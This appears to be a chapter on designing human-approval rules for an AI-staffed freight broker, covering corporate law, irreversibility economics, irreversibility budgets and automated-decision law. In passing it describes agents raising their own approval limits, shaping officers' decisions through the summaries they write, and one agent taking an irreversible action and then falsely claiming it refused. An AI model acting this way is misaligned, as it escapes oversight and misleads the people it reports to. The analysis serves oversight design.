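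The main recent change is an exception in the neighbouring section 272. In 2022 the Delaware Supreme Court ruled that even an insolvent company needs a shareholder vote to dispose of substantially all its assets, as the American Bankruptcy Institute reported. Under this exception, no vote has been needed since 2023 when a lender enforces its claim to assets pledged as security, or when the board instead agrees to a sale that reduces the debt by at least the assets' value. If the broker defaulted on its $30 million loan, the bank could take the pledged assets without a shareholder vote, and the shareholders would probably have little left to protect.

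### Putting a number on fundamental change

The Model Business Corporation Act, a template that many US states follow, makes the question easier to answer in advance. Vermont's version, *Sale of assets other than in regular course of business* (Vermont Statutes Online), requires a vote if a sale would leave the company without a "significant continuing business activity". No vote is needed if the company keeps an activity that represented at least 25 per cent of its total assets and 25 per cent of either its revenue or its pre-tax income in the last financial year. A company that falls short of these figures may still not need a vote, but it can no longer be certain of that.

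Suppose the freight broker plans to sell its refrigerated-freight division, which holds $44 million of the broker's $80 million in assets and brings in $110 million of its $200 million in revenue. The table compares three versions of the sale.

| What the broker keeps | 25% test | Section 271 |
|---|---|---|
| 45% of assets and revenue, earning $3 million a year | No vote | Probably no vote |
| 45% of assets and revenue, losing $2 million a year | No vote | Possibly a vote, as in *Katz* |
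| 20% of assets and 15% of revenue, barely profitable | Probably a vote | Probably a vote |

The tests differ most in the middle row. A sale can pass the 25 per cent test on revenue instead of income, even if it leaves the owners with a failing business. Plant Industries would probably have passed, since it was keeping 49 per cent of its assets and 55 per cent of its sales. But software could apply the 25 per cent test using last year's accounts, whereas the judge in *Hollinger* took more than 80 pages to decide the case.

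The New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq protect shareholders from losing influence by generally requiring a shareholder vote before a company issues new shares equal to 20 per cent or more of its existing shares, either to pay for an acquisition or in a private sale below a minimum price. If a company with 10 million shares issues 2 million more to someone else, an investor's 30 per cent stake falls to 25 per cent. The exchanges also require a vote, whatever the percentage, on any issue of shares that would change who controls the company and on most plans to pay staff in shares.

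British law sets a much lower limit when there is a conflict of interest. Under section 190 of the Companies Act 2006, shareholders must approve any deal in which a company buys a substantial non-cash asset from one of its directors or sells one to a director. An asset is substantial if it is worth more than £100,000, or if it is worth more than £5,000 and more than 10 per cent of the company's net assets. A company with £40 million of net assets therefore needs a shareholder vote to sell a £150,000 flat to a director, although section 190 would not require one for the sale of a £10 million warehouse to a stranger.

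Britain has largely stopped requiring shareholder votes on deals because of their size alone. Until July 2024, companies in the main category of London listings needed shareholder approval for transactions worth 25 per cent or more of the company on any of several measures. The listings regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority, replaced most of these votes with a duty to publish details of the deal. It reasoned that votes added cost, delay and uncertainty, and put British companies at a disadvantage against rival bidders that did not need one. It accepted that the change would allow more risk, and some large investors objected to losing a check on bad acquisitions. But it kept the vote for reverse takeovers, in which a company buys a business as large as itself or one that fundamentally changes what it does.

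The British reform suggests dividing approvals between officers and shareholders. Shareholders are slow to consult, and section 271 requires at least 20 days' notice of their meeting, so a rule should send them few decisions. At the broker, an officer could approve every sale of a business unit, using the 25 per cent test as a guide, and refer a sale to shareholders if it would leave them with a different or doubtful business. The agents would supply the figures but would not decide whether the change was fundamental.

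### Changing who controls later decisions

Months before Hollinger International sold the Telegraph, its controlling shareholder, which Conrad Black ran, amended the company's bylaws to abolish the committee exploring a sale and to require directors to be unanimous on important matters. The amendments would have given Black's side a veto over a $1.2 billion transaction. Strine recalls that the court found them invalid. A spending limit would not have triggered a review of the amendments, because making them cost almost nothing.

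An AI-staffed organisation has its own equivalents of bylaws. They include:

- the agents' permissions, meaning the systems, accounts and tools they can use;
- the approval thresholds and other triggers;
- the list of approvers, and what happens when none of them answers.

A change to any of these can affect thousands of later decisions. Suppose one of the broker's agents raises the approval limit from $200,000 to $2 million. The broker makes 300 decisions a year between those limits, with an average possible loss of $600,000. With the same error rate, catch rate and review cost as before, each review is worth $200, so ending them would cost the broker $60,000 a year. But an agent that raises its own limit may be planning to use the extra freedom, or may have a fault that also affects its other decisions. If one in twenty of the unreviewed decisions were harmful, instead of one in a thousand,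 the cost would be about $4.5 million a year, almost half the broker's pre-tax profit. The higher limit would also remove the reviews most likely to reveal the problem.

*Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) describes a web platform on which AI agents build and run scientific computations on shared computers. An agent can edit files in the user's project and data folders without asking, but it always needs the user's approval to write anywhere else in the user's home directory, because it could otherwise change the configuration that sets its own permissions. It also needs approval every time it submits a computation, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands.

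This rule is easy to enforce because the software checks where a file is, not whether the edit matters. It produces some false alarms, since most files outside the project folders have nothing to do with permissions. It also works only if every file that controls permissions stays out of the folders the agent can edit freely. Thareja and colleagues report that the platform's users have so far mainly been its developers and collaborators who already knew the underlying software. Their case studies show the approval controls operating but do not measure how many dangerous edits the controls prevent.

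### Whether to reserve these changes whatever they cost

The argument for reserving these decisions for humans is that they can't be sensibly ranked by expected loss. The loss from a looser limit depends on decisions that nobody has yet proposed, and the agent asking for the change may benefit from it. Thresholds and lists of approvers also change rarely in a well-run firm, so deciding on every change would take officers little time.

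Permissions are harder, because they can change constantly. If the broker starts 2,000 agents a day and each needs approval to use a few systems, its four officers would each receive 500 requests a day and soon stop reading them. Officers could instead approve a set of permissions for each role, such as booking loads or paying invoices. Software could then give each new agent the permissions of its role, and officers would only need to approve changes to a role or exceptions for individual agents. Delaware law similarly allows a few minor charter amendments, such as a change of name, without a shareholder vote under Section 242, which the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 8 of the Delaware Code* revised in 2026.

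Requiring human approval can also make an emergency response too slow. If criminals take over an agent that can make payments, another agent should be able to cut off its access at once, since an officer can restore that access later. Changes to thresholds and approvers should need human approval whether they tighten or loosen controls. Lowering every threshold to $1 would overwhelm the officers with requests, and removing an approver could leave the decision to the one person whom an agent has learned to persuade.

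A reserved list will also miss informal shifts of control. An agent that writes the summaries officers rely on may gain more influence over their decisions than an agent with wider permissions, and no configuration file would record the change. This limits what the list can achieve, but formal powers still need to be guarded.

There therefore seems to be a strong case for requiring human approval of all changes to thresholds and approvers, regardless of cost. The same case holds for changes to the permissions of a role. The four officers should approve changes to permissions, but the broker's owners, or a director who does not review requests, should approve changes to the thresholds and the list of approvers. The officers would save themselves work by raising a threshold, and they could entrench themselves by choosing who else may approve.

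## Irreversibility

The loss from a mistake depends partly on whether anyone can correct it, so irreversibility is an obvious reason to require human approval. A usable rule needs a narrower definition of irreversibility than Singapore's list implies, because that list would require approval for every email and payment.

### What stops people from undoing an action

Some results are physically impossible to reverse. If the broker's agents leave a cargo of vaccines in an unrefrigerated depot, the vaccines spoil, and no amount of money will make them usable again. Erasing the only copy of a customer's records is also irreversible.

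More often, people could reverse the action, but only at too high a cost. The broker could get out of its three-year haulage contract by reselling the lorry space, at a loss of perhaps $300,000. *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (Sunstein, 2008) suggests that this kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, since people can restore even a lost forest at some price. Economists make a similar point about sunk costs, the money a firm cannot recover. A firm that buys a computer and changes its mind can sell it, but for much less than it paid.

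An action's effects can also persist even when the action itself is easy to reverse. An agent that emails one customer's confidential rates to a competitor can retract the message, but the competitor may already have read it. A firm can reinstate a dismissed worker with back pay and still have lost the worker's trust. Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, counts a loss as irreparable if the available remedy is not enough, and adds that outsiders may never know whether the remedy is enough. Software is likely to miss these cases because its log will record a successful reversal. According to *Revisable by Design*, a 2026 paper on how agents can change course mid-task, an operator can always roll back an agent's own context and beliefs, but can only partly roll back its changes to the outside world.

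Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, made a simpler distinction in his 2015 letter to shareholders, which Retail Week reprinted. Some decisions are one-way doors, which are "consequential and irreversible or nearly irreversible" and call for slow deliberation. Most are two-way doors, which are reversible and should be decided quickly by individuals or small groups with good judgement. Bezos warned that large organisations tend to use the slow process for both, and so become timid and invent less. In the next year's letter, *Jeff, what does Day 2 look like?*, he advised making most decisions with about 70 per cent of the information one would like, because a firm that corrects its mistakes well loses less by being wrong than by being slow. The letters describe how one successful company prefers to work and do not compare its method with any other.

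Bezos's one-way doors are both consequential and irreversible, and an approval rule needs to test for both. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but justifies no special precautions. Similarly, the broker's agents could permanently delete thousands of duplicate photographs, and no officer would need to review the deletion.

### Why waiting can be worth more than acting

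The economic case for treating irreversible acts differently goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). Their example, as Sunstein recounts it, is a redwood forest that its owners could either preserve or log. If they wait, they can still log it next year, but if they log it now, they can't act on anything they later learn about its value. The extra value of keeping the choice open while information arrives is called quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar argument the same year, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994) applied the idea to business investment.

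Suppose the broker's agents can sign an exclusive deal with a new haulier. There is a 70 per cent chance that the haulier is reliable and the deal earns $100,000, and a 30 per cent chance that it is unreliable and the deal loses $150,000. An officer could find out whether the haulier is reliable by calling its former customers, but the delay would cost $10,000. The table gives the results in thousands of dollars.

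| Choice | Reliable haulier (70%) | Unreliable haulier (30%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign now, with no way out | +100 | −150 | 25 |
| Wait for the calls, then decide | +90 | −10 | 60 |
| Sign now, with the right to cancel for 20 | +100 | −20 | 64 |

Signing now has a positive expected value, so it would pass a simple cost-benefit test. Waiting is still better by $35,000, because the broker can then avoid the bad deal. If the broker can cancel for $20,000, signing now is better, because cancelling costs 0.3 × $20,000 = $6,000 on average, which is less than the $10,000 cost of delay. The two choices are equal when cancelling costs about $33,000.

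Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general form. If X is the uncertain payoff and the alternative is to do nothing, the value of being able to learn before deciding is:

E[max(X, 0)] − max(E[X], 0)

E is the expected value. The first term is the result of learning and then choosing, $70,000 in the example. The second is the result of choosing based on the average, $25,000. The difference is $45,000, or $35,000 after the cost of delay. Before that cost, the difference can never be negative, and it does not depend on the firm disliking risk. Fisher concludes that the environmental and investment versions of the idea are equivalent. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, citing later work by Traeger, calls them distinct but related. The disagreement does not affect the haulier example.

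The formula for the value of a review gives the same answers. With a catch rate of 100 per cent, V is 0.3 × $150,000 − $10,000 = $35,000 when the broker cannot cancel, and 0.3 × $20,000 − $10,000 = −$4,000 when it can. A firm that already uses this formula should not add a premium for irreversibility, because that would count the same loss twice.

In the same example, a broker with no time to call anyone should pay up to $39,000 for the right to cancel, since that right raises the expected value from $25,000 to $64,000. Sunstein's *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) likewise advises regulators to buy an "option" to prevent irreversible harm later when they do not yet know how likely or large that harm is. An AI-staffed firm can often get such options at little expense. It can hold outgoing emails for ten minutes, keep deleted files for 30 days and negotiate break clauses, all without using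 much of an officer's time.

### When waiting does not help

Waiting has no value unless it brings information. If the former customers refuse to talk, the broker pays $10,000 for the delay and faces the same gamble, so the expected value falls from $25,000 to $15,000. If the officer's review stops only some of the bad deals, it has to stop more than 22 per cent of them to be worth the delay. An officer who reads only the agent's summary may well stop fewer than that.

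The information may also come from somewhere other than a person. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive with time, whether or not anyone acted. If a credit report on the haulier is due on Thursday, the rule should make the agent wait until then, and an officer's signature on Tuesday would add nothing. In other cases, only acting will produce the information. The broker may be able to learn how a haulier handles fragile cargo only by giving it some, and then a trial load is better than a long delay or a three-year contract.

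Being able to undo a decision likewise helps only if the firm notices its mistake in time. In the example, the broker always noticed a bad deal and cancelled it. If it notices only 80 per cent of bad deals before the right to cancel expires, signing now is worth about $56,000, and waiting is better again. The two options are worth the same when the broker notices about 90 per cent. An action that can be reversed for 24 hours is in practice irreversible for a firm that checks its records once a week.

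Delay can itself be irreversible. The haulier may sign with a competitor while the officer makes calls, and if delay would lose half of the good deals, waiting would be worth no more than signing immediately. Climate policy poses the same problem. A government that waits for better science avoids spending money it could never recover, but allows warming it cannot reverse. Sunstein therefore speaks of "irreversibilities, not irreversibility", and thinks whether to wait depends on how likely and how large the losses are on each side.

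Sunstein describes how several U.S. federal appeals courts used to presume that environmental damage was irreparable, so they were likely to halt a project whose environmental review was inadequate. They made an exception when a halt would itself do irreparable harm. For example, blocking a logging road could prevent workers from removing diseased trees and let the infection spread through a forest. In 1987 the Supreme Court rejected the presumption and told judges to balance the harms, though it accepted that environmental injury is often permanent. An approval rule that freezes every irreversible action until an officer answers would repeat the appeals courts' mistake. The broker's agents need permission to act alone when waiting would clearly do more damage, such as when a refrigeration unit fails on the road at night.

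Timing also matters because officials are less likely to abandon a project that is nearly complete than one that has just begun, even if nothing legally prevents them. Sunstein takes this point from a 1989 opinion by Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge. Breyer thought judges should consider this risk when deciding whether to halt a project that had not had a proper environmental review. If the broker's agents negotiate with a haulier for six weeks and then ask for a signature, the officer will probably be reluctant to refuse. The agents should ask for approval before the negotiations have gone that far, even though each step up to the signature is reversible.

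Economists have little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. The OECD describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values accurately. But in a survey of 158 people about water quality in an Iowa lake, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75 per cent of what respondents would pay for an improvement. An approval rule would probably benefit more from a good estimate of the likely loss than from a refined theory of options.

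### How often agents do something irreversible

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest attempt so far to count irreversible actions. The company sampled 998,481 tool calls, or single uses of a tool by an agent, from the service other firms use to build agents on its Claude models. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. About 80 per cent of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way.

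The 0.8 per cent figure has several weaknesses:

- Claude classified the calls, and privacy rules kept the researchers from inspecting the data themselves.
- Nearly half of the calls were software engineering, where programmers usually keep earlier versions of their work.
- The researchers saw each call alone, so they could not detect a series of small reversible steps that together became irreversible.
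- The data came from one company's models in late 2025 and early 2026, when agents did less than they do now.

Some of the calls may also have been tests or simulations, so the true share of irreversible actions may be lower. The share is almost certainly higher for a firm like the freight broker, because much of its work is sending messages and money.

Even 0.8 per cent of actions would be too many for the broker to review. At 100,000 actions a day, that is 800 reviews, or 200 for each officer, which allows less than two and a half minutes per review. At $100 each, the reviews would cost $20 million over 250 working days, twice the annual profit. The broker can therefore require approval for irreversible actions only when the possible loss reaches a set minimum.

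Anthropic also studied how people supervise Claude Code, its programming agent. New users let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 per cent of sessions, compared with over 40 per cent for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent), compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in, and advises governments against requiring approval of every action. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion because it sells agents. The pattern still makes sense for software, which people can test and correct before release, but stepping in is much less useful once an agent has sent a payment.

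Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. It did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and 11 per cent of its stops were to get approval before acting. Anthropic cautions that it may not stop at the right moments. *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether agents recognise when not to act, found a worse failure, in which an agent takes an irreversible action and then claims to have refused. Detecting this required checking the record of tool calls as well as the agent's final message. The broker's payment and email systems should therefore hold an irreversible action until the approval arrives, so that the rule does not depend on the agent stopping itself.

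### Measuring degrees of irreversibility

Every action is irreversible in the literal sense. In Sunstein's example, a person who plays tennis instead of working can't get the afternoon back. An approval rule therefore needs a measure of how irreversible an action is.

AI researchers proposed measures of irreversibility before agents were in common use. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) deals with systems that learn by trial and error to earn a reward. It defines how reachable one state of the world is from another as the highest expected value of γ^N that the system can achieve, where N is the number of steps taken to get there and γ is a number just below 1. With γ at 0.99, a state ten steps away scores about 0.90, a state 100 steps away about 0.37, and a state the system can never reach again scores 0. The method penalises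 the system when its action makes states harder to reach than they would be from a baseline. *Learning the Arrow of Time* (2019) proposed learning a related measure from experience, using a quantity that tends to rise when the system does something hard to reverse. Both methods need good information about how one state leads to another, which is feasible to get in a small simulation but much harder in a freight market.

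Recent work instead classifies the tools that agents use. *Revisable by Design* counts an action as irreversible if "no compensation exists or its cost is prohibitive". *POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) grades reversibility more finely. A tool call with an exact inverse gets the full score. One that people can reverse only until a deadline gets the full score before the deadline and zero after it. One that they can reverse at a loss gets a partial score, so a booking with a 15 per cent cancellation fee might score 0.85. A call that uses something up or has an effect outside the system scores zero. *Can You Undo It?* (2026) draws on relative reachability and *POLAR*, and evaluates a registry of such classes for agent actions.

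These grades do not distinguish a sent email that wishes a customer a happy new year from one that reveals confidential prices, since both have effects outside the system. The broker could measure the remaining loss in dollars:

L = s × (u + h) + (1 − s) × F

Here s is the chance of noticing the mistake in time, u is the cost of undoing it, h is the harm that remains afterwards, and F is the full loss if nobody notices in time. Suppose two mistakes could each cost the broker $300,000 if nobody notices in time, and the chance of noticing either in time is 95 per cent. The first is a duplicate payment that the bank can return for $500 with no further harm, so L is about $15,500. The second is an email that reveals a customer's rates to a competitor. Retracting it costs nothing but leaves $280,000 of harm, so L is $281,000. If the officers review decisions for which L is more than $200,000,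 they would review the email but not the payment. The figures for s and h would be rough, and the officers, not the agents, should set them in advance for each type of action.

### A budget for irreversible actions

A threshold on single actions misses a series of smaller actions that together commit the firm. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) proposes an irreversibility budget to deal with this in military AI agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (fully reversible, such as reading a database) to 1 (irreversible). The score also reflects how many people or things the action affects and how urgently someone would need to reverse it. Software adds up the scores, and when the total reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause until a person re-authorises it.

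Suppose the broker gives an agent a budget of 2.0 for each customer's job. The scores below are invented.

| Action | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Compare hauliers' published rates | 0 | 0 |
| Email a haulier for a quote | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Book a lorry, with a cancellation fee | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Pay a non-refundable deposit | 0.7 | 1.1 |
| Accept liability for the cargo | 0.8 | 1.9 |
| Email the customer a collection time | 0.1 | 2.0: pause |

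The agent pauses after a trivial email, when it has already accepted liability for the cargo. Sahoo's rule counts only actions the agent has already taken, so the action that reaches the limit has always gone ahead. Sahoo partly addresses this by requiring the agent to present its planned sequence of actions with the projected total, so an officer could see beforehand that the agent plans to accept liability. A separate trigger for any single action with a high score would be more reliable.

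Adding the scores also treats ten emails at 0.1 as equal to one action that nobody can undo. If the broker's agents sent 20,000 such emails a day, they would use 2,000 points. With a budget of 2.0 points per agent, the officers would have to re-authorise agents about 1,000 times a day for emails alone. Scoring routine emails at zero would solve that problem, but it would also exempt an email that reveals a customer's rates, unless the software could distinguish it from a routine one.

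Sahoo adds a collective budget to stop a group of agents from doing great damage while each stays within its own limit. In an invented scenario, eight surveillance drones have 5.0 points each but only 25.0 between them, so they reach the collective limit once they have used an average of about 3.1 points each. The drones never use more than 29 per cent of their budget, so the scenario does not show the limit taking effect. They lose some freedom to act, but this is because other measures of human control have fallen.

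The budget is only a proposal, and Sahoo offers no field evidence for it. He says the measures still need to be calibrated against data, and researchers need to study how much work they would create for the people in charge. He also warns that an adversary could trigger the restrictions to hobble the agents. The broker could easily test the idea by recording the scores for a few months without enforcing a limit, then checking whether the jobs that went wrong had reached higher totals than the rest before the damage was done.

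## Effects on other people and their rights

A firm's accounts leave out losses that fall on anyone else. Suppose the freight broker's agents start sending lorries through a residential street at night, which saves the broker $40,000 a year. If each of the 3,000 residents would pay $100 a year for quiet nights, they lose $300,000 a year between them, but the broker's accounts show only the saving. A haulier that deals with the broker can charge more for taking a risk, but nobody asked the residents whether they would accept the noise.

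Some of these losses return to the firm as lawsuits, fines or lost customers, but only when the people harmed find out what happened and can afford to act. A trigger based on the firm's own possible loss will miss the rest, so L in the formula for the value of a review should include losses to other people. For example, when one of the broker's agents rejects a job applicant, there might be a 5 per cent chance of a mistake that costs the broker $500 and the applicant $8,000. With a catch rate of one half and a cost of $100, a review is worth −$87.50 if only the broker's loss counts and $112.50 if both losses do.

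People also have rights to fair treatment, so an applicant rejected by a faulty system has a grievance even if they find a better job the next day. Lawmakers have had to define which automated decisions are serious enough that people need special protection from them. Some laws identify these decisions by their effect on the person, and others list the areas of life in which a decision counts as serious.

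### Testing the effect on the person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects or "similarly significantly affects" them. Ending someone's tenancy, for example, has a legal effect. The regulation does not define a similarly significant effect, but its preamble mentions recruitment without human intervention and the automatic refusal of online credit. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* lists three exceptions: decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent.

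The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, widened the meaning of "decision" in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA case. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that sells lenders a score for how likely a person is to repay. After a lender refused OQ a loan, OQ tried to find out how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), nobody disputed that refusing credit is serious enough for Article 22, or that software produced the score without human help. But SCHUFA had only supplied the score, so it was unclear whether the score counted as a decision.

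The Court held that the score was itself a decision, provided that the lender "draws strongly" on it. A low score led to a refusal "in almost all cases", according to the passages quoted in Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors*. The Court reasoned that if only the lender's final step counted as a decision, firms could get round Article 22 by splitting the work, and nobody would have to explain the score. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* notes that the judgment also treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so a firm breaks it even if the person affected never complains.

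Much of an AI-staffed firm works like the SCHUFA arrangement, with one party acting on another's score. At the broker, one agent might score self-employed drivers for reliability while another offers loads only to those who score above 70. An officer who approves each offer without knowing how the score works has left the choice to the scoring agent. By the Court's reasoning, the officers should review the scoring method, which would also take far less time than reviewing every offer.

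Britain has kept the effect test but loosened the rules for decisions that meet it. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a "significant decision" is one with a legal or similarly significant effect. Since 5 February 2026, firms have generally been free to automate such decisions if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". Ministers may also specify by regulation which kinds of decision do or do not have a similarly significant effect, so the test could gradually become a list.

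### Listing the kinds of decision

The EU's AI Act relies on a list. Its Annex III names eight areas, which include education, employment, policing, migration and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. AI systems for the listed uses are "high-risk" unless Article 6(3) exempts them. It exempts a system that poses no significant risk of harm to people, for example because it does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers four kinds of work:

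- narrow procedural tasks;
- improving work that a person has already finished;
- spotting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, without replacing a person's assessment;
- preparing for an assessment.

The exemption never covers a system that profiles people, which means using their personal data to evaluate or predict things about them. The broker's scoring agent would therefore stay high-risk even if its scores were only preparatory.

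These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment in force since July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) treats the EU's agreement to delay as a sign of the same worry about overregulation that led Colorado to abandon its 2024 act before it took effect.

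Colorado's replacement, which the governor signed on 14 May 2026, is narrower. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates automated technology used in a "consequential decision", meaning one about a person's access to, eligibility for, selection for or compensation for a "covered domain". The domains are education, employment, housing, financial services, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. The technology must also "materially influence" the decision, which means its output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. The act excludes advertising, fraud prevention and routine scheduling.

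The act takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a pending legal challenge by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The state's attorney general must adopt detailed rules by the same date, and issued a revised draft on 6 October. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected for the US Chamber of Commerce that the draft presumes material influence too readily, and asked for at least twelve months to comply.

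California's privacy regulator put its list in regulations that took effect in January 2026, though businesses have until 1 January 2027 to comply with the rules on automated decisions. The regulations define a "significant decision" as one that results in the "provision or denial" of financial services, housing, education, health care, or employment or independent contracting opportunities or compensation (quoted in PYMNTS). Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC* that California exempts smaller businesses, roughly those with annual revenue below $28 million that don't handle or sell much personal data, while Colorado has no size exemption. With $200 million in revenue, the freight broker would be too large for California's exemption.

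The US government combines an effect test with a list for its own agencies. In memorandum M-25-21 (2025), the White House budget office, OMB, defines AI as "high-impact" when its output is a "principal basis" for decisions with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on interests such as civil rights, access to credit or jobs, and health and safety. The memorandum also lists 15 categories that agencies must presume to be high-impact, such as medical diagnosis and decisions on federal benefits. An official can rebut the presumption only in writing, and the agency must publish a summary. Agencies had until April 2026 to apply the required safeguards or stop using the AI. The broker could copy this design by presuming that every dismissal needs approval and requiring an officer, not an agent, to record the reason for any exception.

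### Who starts the human review, and when

These laws differ less in their definitions than in what they require of people.

| Law | Human role | Who starts it | When | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person takes part in the decision, unless an exception applies | The organisation | Before | In force |
| UK act of 2025 | Human intervention in an automated decision | The person affected | After | In force since February 2026 |
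| EU AI Act, Annex III | Trained overseers who can override or stop the system | The organisation | During use | Postponed to December 2027 |
| Colorado | Review of an adverse decision, where commercially reasonable | The person affected | After | Due in January 2027 |
| California | An alternative process for people who opt out, or a human appeal | The person affected | Before (opt-out) or after (appeal) | Compliance due in January 2027 |
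| OMB memorandum | Oversight suited to the use, with human review and appeal where appropriate | The agency; the person affected for appeals | Before, during or after | Safeguards due since April 2026 |

Only Article 22 of the GDPR comes close to requiring human approval, and its exceptions allow many automated decisions. When an exception applies, the person affected can usually still ask for human intervention afterwards. The AI Act requires organisations to assign people to oversee high-risk systems but doesn't generally require those people to approve each decision. OMB accepts that human approval is sometimes impractical, such as when a safety mechanism must act immediately to prevent harm.

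Review on request uses officers' time well. For example, the broker might reject 2,000 applicants a year and be wrong about 40 of them. If half of the wrongly rejected applicants appeal and 5 per cent of the others do, the officers receive 118 appeals, of which 20 are justified. About 17 per cent of the cases they review then contain a mistake, compared with 2 per cent if they reviewed every rejection. The share is higher because applicants know things about themselves that the agent did not, so those wrongly rejected are more likely to appeal.

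But the other 20 wrongly rejected applicants get no review. They may not know that they can appeal, or may think it pointless. An appeal can also come too late. Colorado allows a firm 30 days to explain an adverse decision, and by then the broker may have given the job to someone else. Appeals suit decisions that the firm can still correct when the complaint arrives, such as refusing a loan. A person needs to be involved beforehand if the firm couldn't correct the decision by then, as when it refuses urgent medical treatment.

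### Four hard cases

The table applies the definitions to four decisions the broker's agents might make. It assumes that the broker operates in each place, that the rules now due in 2027 are in force, and that no person takes part in any of the decisions.

| Decision | GDPR and UK effect test | EU AI Act | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rejecting a job application | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered, but often without an opt-out or appeal |
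| Showing a targeted advertisement | Rarely covered | Covered for job advertisements | Excluded | Excluded |
| Dropping a supplier | Covered only for an individual who suffers a serious loss | Possibly covered for a self-employed driver | Not covered | Covered for an individual contractor |
| Charging a million customers $1 more | Almost certainly not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

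The job application is the easiest case, but even here a business's duties vary. Zweifel-Keegan notes that California requires no opt-out or appeal when a business uses software solely to assess an applicant's ability to do the job, provided the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An applicant who scored badly because of a fault in the software might therefore have no right to human review.

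A list of high-consequence decisions can leave out harmful advertising. California's list expressly excludes "advertising to a consumer", as AdExchanger's *Behavioral Ads Get a Break but Not a Free Pass* reports, and that is sensible for most advertisements. European data protection authorities took much the same view of Article 22 in guidelines they adopted in 2018, but they made an exception for advertisements that exploit a known weakness, such as offers of high-interest loans shown repeatedly to someone in financial difficulty. The AI Act rightly covers targeted job advertisements, because people can't apply for a job they never hear about. If the broker's agents showed its advertisements for drivers only to men under 40, women who never heard about the jobs would have no rejection to contest.

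The dropped supplier is a harder case. A small haulier might get 80 per cent of its income from the broker. Switching to another haulier may cost the broker nothing, but it could ruin this one. If the haulier is a company, Article 22 and the two state laws don't apply, because they protect individuals. If it is one self-employed driver, the decision is covered by California's list, which includes "independent contracting opportunities", but not by Colorado's, which covers only work that may create an employer-employee relationship.

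The agents may also stop offering the haulier loads without ever making an identifiable decision to drop it. OMB's memorandum, which covers effects on an "individual or entity", recognises that harm can arise when AI "silently declines to take an action". To catch this, the broker could require an officer's approval before its agents halve the monthly work of any haulier known to get most of its income from the firm.

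None of the laws in the table covers a small, uniform fee charged to many people. Say the broker has started a parcel service with a million customers, and its agents add a $1 handling fee to every bill. The broker gains $1 million from its customers, equal to a tenth of its annual pre-tax profit, so a trigger based on the firm's own losses would not fire. The effect test would not catch the fee either, because it considers each person separately and a dollar is not a significant effect on anybody. Colorado's law covers some prices, but only "differentiated" ones that are likely to materially limit a person's access to a covered domain. The Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation* (2026) describes a separate bill, which the governor vetoed, on prices set from surveillance data about individual consumers. That bill would probably not have applied to a uniform fee either.

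Lowering the threshold does not fix the test, because it is applied to each person separately and does not account for their total loss. It requires approval only if at least one person's loss exceeds the amount that counts as significant. If that amount were $500, the agents would need approval to overcharge one customer by $600, but not to overcharge a million customers by $499 each, a total of $499 million.

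An approval rule can deal with this by adding a limit on the total cost. At the broker, an officer would review any decision that could cost one person more than $500 or everyone affected more than $200,000 in total. Both the $1 fee and the night route would then need approval. None of the laws on individual decisions would cover the night route, because the broker decided nothing about any particular resident. The rule still needs the limit for one person, since a $150,000 cost is far worse when it falls on a single family than when 150,000 people share it.

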